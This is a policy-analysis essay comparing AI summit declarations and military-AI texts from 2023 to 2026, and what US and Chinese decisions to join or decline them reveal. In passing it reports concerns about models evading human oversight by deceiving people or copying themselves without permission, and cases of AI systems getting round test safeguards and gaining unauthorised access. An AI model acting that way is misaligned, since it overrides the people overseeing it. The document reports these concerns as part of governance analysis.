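Ministers went much further the next day. In their statement, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces, they described two severe risks. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.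 This is the only deadline for a policy in any of the five texts. The ministers also recognised their growing role in promoting outside evaluations of dangerous models developed in their countries.

Even the Ministerial Statement contains no limit on AI development. The ministers planned to find the thresholds, but did not promise to act if a model crossed one. They also recognised a role for governments in setting up risk management frameworks, but only for "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which leaves out models a company uses only internally.

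The Paris statement is about different problems. Its priorities include wider access to AI, less market concentration, better jobs and sustainability. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) uses the word "risks" once, for the risks of AI to "information integrity", and does not mention thresholds or tests. The signatories reaffirmed a commitment to start a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI at the UN, but this added little because the UN General Assembly had already adopted the plan for both in September 2024. The largest project in the text, the platform for public interest AI, belongs to its "founding members", so other signatories didn't have to contribute.

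The signatories also praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety". By joining, China praised the Seoul summit nine months after it had stayed off the ministers' list there. Praise commits a signatory to little, so this is only a small reason to doubt that China had rejected the whole Seoul agenda.

The New Delhi text (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) does not contain the words "safe", "safety", "risk" or "harm". The list of those that joined, published with the text, has since grown to 90 countries and two organisations. Six times in the text, governments "take note" of an initiative or document, which in UN practice signals neither approval nor disapproval. One of these documents is a charter on spreading access to AI. According to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), only 25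 countries and organisations have endorsed it, so most of the governments that took note of the charter evidently did not want to endorse it.

The verbs in a declaration are a better guide to how much it requires than the number of times it uses the word "voluntary". The Bletchley Declaration never uses the word, but it leaves governments almost as free as the New Delhi one does. Governments "resolve" to cooperate in the Bletchley text and "plan" to set thresholds in the Ministerial Statement, so a critic could later ask whether they had done so. Where governments only take note of something, a critic would have little to check.

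The Ministerial Statement is the most demanding of the five on dangers from frontier AI, and the New Delhi declaration is the least, though the Paris statement is only slightly more demanding. On social and multilateral questions, the Paris statement is clearly the most demanding. Apart from the leaders' declaration, which China had no chance to join, each government is missing only from the text that was most ambitious on one of these two subjects: China from the Ministerial Statement and the United States from the Paris statement.

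### How "safe" became "secure"

The Seoul ministers and the Paris signatories both wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy". A year after Paris, the New Delhi signatories wanted it to be "secure, trustworthy and robust". India had used the word "safe" while preparing the summit. One of the summit's seven working groups, co-chaired by India, Brazil and Japan, was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and met in Chennai on 10 and 11 December 2025, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, on Sunil Abraham's website. The matching part of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI".

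The change came before the last round of negotiations. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft dated 10 February, nine days before governments adopted the text. This draft is marked "revised" and already has the new heading and the phrase "secure, trustworthy and robust". The version the Council circulated on 13 February has the same wording. The final declaration differs from both only in small corrections, such as "to foster" for "to fostering", and in the list of endorsers.

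The EU got involved in the text fairly late. A Council paper of 15 January, recorded in the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), still concerned the European Commission's plan to begin talks on a declaration. The switch from "safe" to "secure" therefore probably happened between the Chennai meeting and 10 February. However, no earlier draft seems to be public, so the word "safe" may have appeared only in the working group's language and never in the declaration.

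Nobody involved appears to have said publicly who wanted the change. The US, Britain or India could have suggested "secure", and the other two would have had little reason to object. The US is the most obvious candidate, because it had taken "safety" out of the name of its own institute and Kratsios spoke at the summit against a focus on safety. But Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, as Singh and colleagues note, and India wanted to talk about practical uses of AI in developing countries. China had even less reason to object, since the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safe" and "secure".

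In English, "safety" usually covers any harm that an AI system might cause, including by accident, while "security" mostly means protection from people who attack or misuse it. A model that deceives its own developers is plainly a safety problem, but it is a security problem only in a loose sense.

Commentators disagree about how much the New Delhi signatories gave up. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* cites the sentence about "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI as a sign that safety was still a consideration. Singh and colleagues stress that the word "safety" is missing from the declaration and describe a move towards security and public trust.

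The text of the New Delhi declaration supports Singh and colleagues better. One sentence looks like a milder version of a sentence in the Bletchley declaration. In 2023, governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of how to address them was "especially urgent". In 2026, they wrote only that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". A government that did not believe in catastrophic risks from AI could have joined the New Delhi declaration without misrepresenting its views.

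### Why the US and the UK refused the Paris statement

US officials do not seem to have published a reason for refusing to sign in Paris. Their public statements were more general, chiefly Vance's warning against excessive regulation. News reports have often treated his speech as the explanation. *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, an AFP news agency report in the Oman Observer, links the missing US signature to a warning that regulation could hold back innovation.

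But the Paris statement contains no rules for companies and does not ask governments to write any. One of its priorities is to make innovation in AI "thrive". Vance's complaint about regulation fits the EU's AI Act much better than the text he declined to sign.

The press reported objections at the time to the language on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, and these fit the text far better. The passages on the UN panel and dialogue are multilateral, and the title refers to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The aim of reducing market concentration might also have worried a government whose companies dominate the market, though it is not among the reported objections.

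The New Delhi text offers some indirect support for the press reports. It lacks the safety language, the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", and any reference to the UN, human rights or gender equality, and it promises to respect "national sovereignty". The Trump administration signed the declaration after these changes.

Some of the earlier aims remained in different words. Governments in New Delhi still wanted AI to help "all sections of society" and worried about its demands on energy and natural resources, although they now discussed these demands as a matter of efficiency and cost. If the reported objections were the real ones, the US seems to have minded the wording at least as much as the aims. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, instead took the US endorsement as a sign that the industry approved of the text, according to Free Malaysia Today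 (2026), which carried the same AFP report.

These objections may have been Republican rather than more broadly American. In May 2024 the Biden administration joined the Seoul Declaration, in which leaders promised to promote "gender diversity" and the "environmentally sustainable" development of AI. Nine months later the Trump administration reportedly found similar language in the Paris statement unacceptable. The comparison is not exact, because the Paris statement had much more of this language. Still, the texts are better evidence that the new administration disliked social and environmental commitments than that it cared less about catastrophic risk, because the Paris statement contained no commitments on catastrophic risk for it to reject.

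The UK gave its reasons openly. According to Singh and colleagues, the British government said that the statement wasn't clear enough about global governance and did not go far enough on what AI means for national security. The Future of Life Institute had also urged governments not to sign, because it thought the text too vague. The US, by contrast, reportedly stayed out because of what the statement already contained, a difference that a list of signatories doesn't show.

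Britain's explanation doesn't fully account for its decision to join the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less about global governance than the Paris one and only a few general remarks about security. If Britain had refused in Paris purely because the text contained too little on these subjects, it should have refused again. It may have lowered its expectations, or been reluctant to sign in Paris without the US, a reason that no longer applied a year later. The government's stated reason is better evidence than a guess, but a government that declines an agreement will naturally choose a reason that makes it look responsible.

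### How one set of preferences can produce different decisions

Political scientists often use a spatial model to study such choices. In the model, each text and each government's ideal have positions on a scale. A government joins if the text is closer to its ideal than the status quo is, where the status quo is the situation that continues if it doesn't join.

Suppose the scale measures commitment to limits on frontier AI, from 0 for none to 1 for very strict limits. The status quo is 0, and a government's ideal is 0.4. The government joins any text closer to its ideal than the status quo is, so it joins any text between 0 and 0.8. It joins a text at 0.7, which is 0.3 away from its ideal, and declines one at 0.9, which is 0.5 away. An observer might conclude from these two decisions that the government had lost interest in AI safety, even though only the text had changed.

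If observers knew where the texts were on the scale, such a pair of decisions would place a government's ideal within a narrow range. Joining shows that the ideal is more than halfway from the status quo to the text, and declining shows that it is less than halfway. The government that joined at 0.7 and declined at 0.9 must therefore have an ideal between 0.35 and 0.45. Joining a text at 0.1, perhaps a generous position for the New Delhi declaration, shows only that a government's ideal is above 0.05.

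The British refusal doesn't fit this simple version. A government with an ideal of 0.9 should join even a text at 0.1, since a weak commitment is slightly better for it than none. It would refuse only if it thought joining would make things worse. Suppose it believed the Seoul texts had already raised the status quo to 0.3, and that a vague new statement at 0.1 would replace them. The status quo would then be 0.6 from its ideal and the new text 0.8, so it would decline. A government that wanted almost no limits would join the same text. The Future of Life Institute's advice makes sense if the institute believed this too, or if it expected a failed declaration to lead to a stronger one.

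### Adding a second dimension

The Paris statement contained almost nothing about limits and a great deal about inclusion, the environment and the UN, so describing it requires a second scale, also from 0 to 1, for social and multilateral content. A government now compares texts by their distance from its ideal on a plane. A text that differs from that ideal by 0.3 on one scale and 0.4 on the other is 0.5 away, by Pythagoras' theorem.

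In the following example, government A wants moderate limits on frontier AI and very little social and multilateral content, so its ideal is at 0.4 on the first scale and 0.1 on the second. Government B wants few limits and a lot of social and multilateral content, so its ideal is at 0.1 and 0.6. The status quo is at 0 on both scales, which is 0.41 from A's ideal and 0.61 from B's. Each government joins a text only if the text is closer to its ideal than the status quo is.

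| Text | Limits | Social and multilateral content | Distance from A | A's decision | Distance from B | B's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Bletchley | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.14 | Joins | 0.45 | Joins |
| Like the Seoul Ministerial Statement | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.36 | Joins | 0.67 | Declines |
| Like Paris | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.67 | Declines | 0.10 | Joins |
| Like New Delhi | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.32 | Joins | 0.40 | Joins |

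Government A's record on these four texts matches that of the United States, and government B's matches China's, if China did have the chance to join the Ministerial Statement. Neither government changes its mind. A loss of interest in safety therefore doesn't explain why A refuses the Paris-like text, and new concern about AI doesn't explain why B signs again after Seoul.

The example shows that the record alone cannot rule out the possibility that both governments' preferences stayed constant. Because the positions are invented to match the record, the example is not evidence that they did. With only four decisions to explain, someone free to choose the positions could account for almost any record.

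The example also unrealistically treats the US as one government. Suppose the Biden administration was like A, but the Trump administration's ideal is at 0.1 for limits and 0 for the rest. The status quo is then only 0.1 from the Trump administration's ideal, while the New Delhi text is 0.2 away because of its social content, so the administration would be expected to decline both times. Its signature in New Delhi would need another explanation. Perhaps the text is even emptier than the table assumes, or good relations with India were worth a small concession. One signature is compatible with both explanations, so choosing between them would take evidence from outside the summits.

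### Why UN votes are easier to compare

Researchers who study voting in the UN General Assembly have a similar problem. They often measure how similar two countries' preferences are by counting how often the countries vote together, but the agenda changes. If the Assembly votes more on the Middle East and less on decolonisation than it did the year before, two countries may appear to have drifted apart even though both would have voted as before on the old agenda.

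Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017) worked around this in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, using votes from 1946 to 2012. Their model gives every country an ideal position on a single scale for each year. They interpret this position as the country's attitude to the US-led liberal order. Each resolution has two cut-off points on the same scale, one between voting yes and abstaining and one between abstaining and voting no. A country's vote depends on where its ideal position falls relative to these points, plus some random error.

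The important step is that Bailey and colleagues keep the cut-off points the same each year for repeated resolutions, which the Assembly votes on year after year with almost no change in content. If a country switches its vote on one of these, the model attributes the switch to a change in the country's position or to chance, rather than to a change in the text.

Suppose the cut-off between voting yes and abstaining on a repeated resolution is 0.5, and countries above it vote yes. A country that votes yes one year and abstains the next has probably moved from above 0.5 to below it. If the second vote had been on a new resolution, the cut-off might have been 0.8, and the country could have stayed at 0.6 throughout. Once the repeated votes have given the model rough positions for a hundred countries, it can estimate a new resolution's cut-offs from how those countries voted on it.

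The UN General Assembly's resolution against the US embargo on Cuba barely changed from year to year, so changes in American policy are easy to see in the US votes on it. The US voted against it every year from 1992 to 2015, abstained in 2016 under Barack Obama, and voted against it again in 2017 under Donald Trump.

Every AI summit host has written a new text on a new theme, so no two summits have asked governments to join the same text. There are also far fewer decisions to study. The summits have produced five lists of who joined, while the UN General Assembly takes dozens of recorded votes a year, in which governments can also vote no or abstain. Every government that attended the Bletchley summit joined its declaration, so there are no refusals from which to estimate how demanding the text was.

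The Bletchley Declaration comes closest to being a repeated text, because New Zealand was able to join it almost a year late. The British government last updated the declaration's page on 13 February 2025, two days after the Paris summit, and the page still lists both the US and China. This is very weak evidence that either government still agrees with the text, since neither had to do anything to stay on the list.

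Switzerland could easily ask governments at the 2027 Geneva summit to reaffirm the Bletchley paragraph on catastrophic harm, word for word and separately from the main declaration. If the US or China refused to reaffirm text it accepted in 2023, objections to wording about sustainability or the UN in the main declaration could not explain the refusal.

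## What both governments did when a declaration asked for limits

The United States and China both declined to join a declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The declaration set out 20 principles for how armed forces should test and control AI. Two weeks later, both countries joined the New Delhi declaration, which required almost nothing of governments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were in power on both occasions, and the race between their countries can hardly have changed in two weeks. The obvious explanation is that the military declaration was more demanding.

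Another explanation is that governments are more guarded about weapons than about AI in general. Two texts from later in 2026 help distinguish between these explanations, because they deal with frontier AI rather than armed forces. They go further than anything the AI summits produced, calling for tests before release, outside evaluators, accident reports and ways to shut models down. These are limits only in a loose sense, because neither text caps how powerful a model may be.

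### Three summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, several months before Bletchley. According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the US and China were among the more than 50 countries that endorsed the first summit's "Call to Action" at The Hague. The second summit took place in Seoul in September 2024, separately from the AI summit there in May. The US was among the more than 60 countries that endorsed its "Blueprint for Action", but China was not. Neither government endorsed the third text, "Pathways to Action", at A Coruña.

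Some news reports give a different record for The Hague. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn, describes the US but not China as joining at the first two summits. This is correct only for Seoul. The error makes it look as if China never joined, when it joined at The Hague and then stopped.

The texts became more specific over time. The Call to Action mostly asked governments to use military AI responsibly and in line with international law, and invited them to draw up national strategies. The Blueprint added detail on risk assessment and human control. Pathways to Action affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourages clear chains of command, as Dawn reported. It also covers risk assessments, robust testing, training for operators, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security".

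That last phrase lets each government decide what it shares, and the whole text is non-binding. The drafters also left out the most demanding ideas available to them. An expert commission linked to the summits had made five core recommendations in September 2025, and RSIS found only two of them in the text. The other three were a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts.

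Even so, support fell. When the summit closed, 35 of the 85 countries attending had joined, and 40 had joined by 26 February. Most attending countries did not sign at A Coruña, so the US and China did not stand out by not signing, as they would have at New Delhi. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. If many governments with no hope of leading in military AI also stayed out, staying out is weaker evidence that a government wants to lead.

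The Biden administration joined both texts it was offered in this series, and the Trump administration declined the only one it was offered. That looks more like a change of course than the US record at the AI summits does, but joining had required little of Biden's officials. The Pentagon updated its rules on autonomous weapons in January 2023, and at The Hague the US launched a separate political declaration on military AI, which China did not join. The Call to Action and the Blueprint were shallow for the US by the test Downs and colleagues proposed for treaties, because both texts called for things the US had already decided to do.

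### What each government said about A Coruña

China's foreign ministry published an account of its delegation's remarks, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the ministry's arms control department, told the summit that countries should "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage" and keep weapon systems under human control at all times. He wanted the UN to have a role and said China would not enter an AI arms race but would continue to develop AI for its armed forces.

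The account gives no reason for China's decision not to join, and much of what Li asked for resembles the text his government turned down. Both include human control or responsibility, references to international law, and risk management by governments. China therefore probably didn't object to those principles in general. It might have objected to the more practical parts, such as telling other governments how it oversees its military AI, or to the text's origin in a Dutch and South Korean initiative outside the UN.

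According to Geopolitechs' summary, Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, wrote that China declined the rules because it had doubts about vague principles like "responsible use" and feared that the rules would preserve the West's technological lead. China was also catching up quickly in military AI and wanted room to continue, Jin wrote. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party's Beijing committee, so the explanation is probably acceptable to officials, but it is not a government statement. It is also rather candid, since declining rules in order to keep catching up means putting advantage ahead of restraint.

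Jin's explanation of the American decision is less reliable. Jin thought the US wanted to protect its lead and stay free to use autonomous weapons, and that it disliked writing standards with China. This is plausible, but Jin is a Chinese journalist writing about a rival country, and describes the US as refusing "binding" rules when the text was not binding. The US government does not seem to have given a reason.

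Relations with Europe may have played a part. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the dispute over Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of big technology companies. American officials could therefore have refused to sign in February 2026 to snub the European host, whatever they thought about military AI.

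The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves when their adversaries did not. His description also fits an assurance game. In either game, a government gains little by joining a declaration that its rival refuses. China had already declined at Seoul, so by 2026 the US could expect to be alone again if it joined, and China could expect the same of Trump's US. Each refusal may have made the other more likely, which makes it harder to infer from either government's decision how it ranked the possible outcomes.

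### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page appeal on the most capable AI models. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It begins with recent cases of AI systems getting round test safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems, and then makes three requests:

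- Companies should develop open safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

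The third request goes well beyond the thresholds in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, because someone would call a meeting when a model crossed one. None of the AI summit texts mentions verification, and without it neither the US nor China could be confident that the other was keeping a promise. But governments would only "explore" such an institution, so a government could join the Call and later decide against creating one.

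The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries as signatories in its press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The 22 include Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and both Finland's president and its prime minister. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries, perhaps because Finland has two signatories. The list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The US and China are not on it, nor are the UK, Japan or India.

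France was not on the list either. Two days after the launch, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that Paris had not signed "for now" and that the French minister for AI had not commented. The article warned against reading a missing signature as opposition to the idea. The warning proved sound, because seven weeks later France hosted a declaration of its own that credited the Call with helping to lay the groundwork.

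Neither organiser seems to have said whether it approached Washington or Beijing before the launch. By the definition used for the AI summits, both governments have since had a chance to join, because the Call remains open to leaders of other countries, according to the Finnish page. But not joining is a weak kind of refusal, because nobody had to turn down a host in person, and a government that had not yet considered the text would look the same as one that had rejected it. Neither government appears to have explained its absence.

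If Beijing did consider the Call, its absence is hard to reconcile with the view that China supports shared rules. The Call gives the UN a role, says that AI must stay under human control, and warns against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. China has taken all three positions since 2023. The Call is also hard to dismiss as a Western initiative, because the presidents of Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa signed it. South Africa also belongs to China's WAICO, so a government can evidently support both. Unlike China's usual proposals, the Call also asks for mandatory testing, outside evaluators and verification.

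However, Beijing might dislike a new international institution that would compete with WAICO, even if it had no objection to testing. The text alone doesn't show which of the two reasons applies.

The UN institution alone is enough to explain the US absence. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, and the Call comes closer to proposing it than any AI summit text does.

Most of the governments that did join had little to lose, because few of them have companies that train frontier models. They were asking for limits on other countries' companies. Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, was fairly open about this. Asked what an appeal would change, he said that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool, and that the leading research was in the hands of a few companies in a few countries (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt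 KI-initiativ*). A signature from Washington or Beijing would have meant far more than one from Oslo, and was harder to get, because the US and China have frontier companies to limit.

### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. Their declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), is separate from the statement governments adopted at the Paris summit in 2025. Unlike that statement, it names the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with "loss of control".

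The full version of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, has commitments for both governments and companies. They agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also want to share information about serious incidents. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers commit to disclose known risks and to install mechanisms for shutting their models down, "including during training and internal use". The declaration is therefore stricter on internal use than the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

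Much of the rest is softer. Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and the signatories would explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it sets no shared risk limits. A company could comply with the whole declaration and still train an extremely dangerous model, as long as it could switch the model off.

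Neither the US nor China appears on either of two lists of signatories. The lists have different counts, as they did for the AI summits. The Dutch government lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. Stanciuc lists six, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, but includes one more company. The Dutch list is probably more reliable on governments because it comes from one of the signatories.

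If the Dutch list is right, France, Japan and the UK all joined a text on testing and loss of control within seven weeks of their absence from the Call's launch. This is another reason not to infer much from the American and Chinese absences from the Call alone.

The American absence from the Paris Call is easier to interpret than China's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, so the US government knew about the declaration and very probably had the chance to join it. It is unclear whether Macron invited China. Chinese companies are also missing from the signatories, which may mean that nobody from China took part, or that Chinese participants did not sign.

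The Paris Call omits most of the wording that reportedly deterred the US from signing the 2025 Paris statement. The new text has no section on sustainability and no proposal for a UN body, and it mentions the UN only in reference to a Security Council meeting. It relies on an existing network of national testing institutes, which the American institute helps to convene. The rest mostly covers evaluation, safety standards, liability and reporting, so if the Trump administration objected to the text, it most likely objected to some of those provisions.

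That does not show that the US government opposes testing, which its own institute carries out. American officials may simply have refused to endorse a French-led framework for regulating companies that are mostly American. Among the large American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined, while Google and Meta did not. The three that joined evidently found the commitments acceptable, so the government joining as well would probably have done little harm to the American industry.

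### What Washington and Beijing told each other

While the two governments did not join other governments' texts, they were holding their own talks on AI. On 20 September, the day before the Call appeared, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. The next day's reports, including Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026), described plans for a regular dialogue. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would have a direct line for incidents, then discuss procedures and try to agree on the main dangers. His examples of these dangers were uncontrollable AI agents and non-state groups, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bessent*.

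Xi's state visit to Washington ended a few days later with both countries announcing a "communication channel" for AI incidents. AFP judged in *Les Etats-Unis et la Chine ouvrent "un canal de communication" sur l'IA* (2026), carried by Boursorama, that the visit had brought much pomp and few results. The channel is the firmest of the 2026 understandings because both governments announced it. It lets each government contact the other after an accident but doesn't limit what either can build.

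On 29 September, Trump met the heads of most of the large American AI companies, several of whom had been calling for slower development. *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid* (Gillund, 2026) reports that he then rejected both a slowdown and safety cooperation with China, less than a week after the state visit. Perhaps he saw a hotline as a precaution and "cooperation" as something that would hold American companies back. Or his position may have depended on whom he had just been talking to.

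The November meeting in Shenzhen produced warmer words, but it is harder to say what the two leaders agreed. Three separate accounts exist:

- Trump said that he and Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).
- China's account of the talks, as Thorbecke describes it, said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". It is a written account, but only one side wrote it.
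- Bessent said that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

The joint text that the two leaders issued in Shenzhen with Russia does not mention AI. So as of early December 2026, there is no public sentence on limiting AI that both governments have signed. The American and Chinese accounts are compatible, and both include "human control" in some form. But only Bessent has described an agreement on military decisions, which would be narrower and easier to test than a general wish to keep AI under control.

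In public, the leaders still disagreed about who else should be involved. Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l'IA* (2026) reported on 19 November that Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi wanted to cooperate on safety. Trump had just spoken of joint guardrails, however, so his rejection may not have been total. China had not joined any of the year's three most demanding texts, which casts doubt on Xi's offer. Both men could still be consistent if they have different agreements in mind, perhaps a deal with Xi alone for Trump and a framework that China helps to lead for Xi.

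### Limits in general, or limits written by others

The table sets each text or understanding beside whichever of the three views it supports.

| Date | Text or understanding | United States | China | View it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to Action, The Hague | Joined | Joined | None, because the text was general enough for almost anyone |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Joined | Declined | Counts against Chinese support for shared rules |
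| February 2026 | Pathways to Action, A Coruña | Declined | Declined | Both put advantage first, and to some extent that Washington moved |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Not on the launch list | Not on the launch list | Both put advantage first, but weakly, because an invitation is not certain |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Announced | Announced | None, because rivals in a race also want to hear about accidents |
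| November 2026 | Paris Call | Took part in the meeting, did not join | Did not join, invitation uncertain | Advantage first for the US, little about China |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Spoke more generally of human control | None until both sides put it in writing |

No row gives much support to the view that Beijing wants shared rules. China joined only the first and most general of the five declarations, and the US role cannot explain every case in which it stayed out, since the hosts were Dutch, South Korean, Spanish, Nordic and French. But the rows that support "advantage first" show only that the two governments stayed out of limits somebody else wrote, which a government might do even if it would accept limits in some other form.

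There is some evidence that both governments accept limits more readily when they write the text themselves. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. The comparison is imperfect because the resolution covered more than the Lima sentence did, but both governments declined to support at the UN something close to what they had affirmed with each other.

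China also didn't vote for a text on nuclear risks at the UN, which is particularly awkward for Beijing because Li told the A Coruña summit that the UN should play its part in governing military AI. That position would be a reasonable ground for declining a text from outside the UN, but it doesn't explain the UN vote.

Both governments are also willing to restrict AI on their own, as with China's security assessments and the American restriction on Anthropic's models. Each can change its own rules without asking the other or admitting inspectors. A shared limit would take away some of that freedom, and neither seems to have accepted that loss so far.

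More refusals to sign other governments' declarations would do little to show whether Washington or Beijing might accept a limit it had helped to write. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Washington would refuse any limit shared with China and that it would accept one it had helped to write. If either kind of government would decline something like the Paris Call 90% of the time, the American absence leaves the observer at 50%. The bilateral talks are more informative. Suppose there was a 30% chance of a written limit by December if Washington was open to one, and a 5% chance if it was not. No such limit appeared, so the observer's estimate that Washington is open to one should fall from 50% to about 42%. If one had appeared, the estimate would have risen to about 86%.

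The numbers are made up, but they suggest that three months of vague talks are not yet a reason to give up on a bilateral agreement, though they give little reason to hope for one either. Whether officials write down what Bessent described matters more than whether either leader repeats it.

Britain's coming G20 presidency may provide a better test of how the US and China respond to limits written by others. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc. The US and China are both G20 members, so if Burnham produces a text that asks for testing or verification, it will be clear that both were invited to join it.
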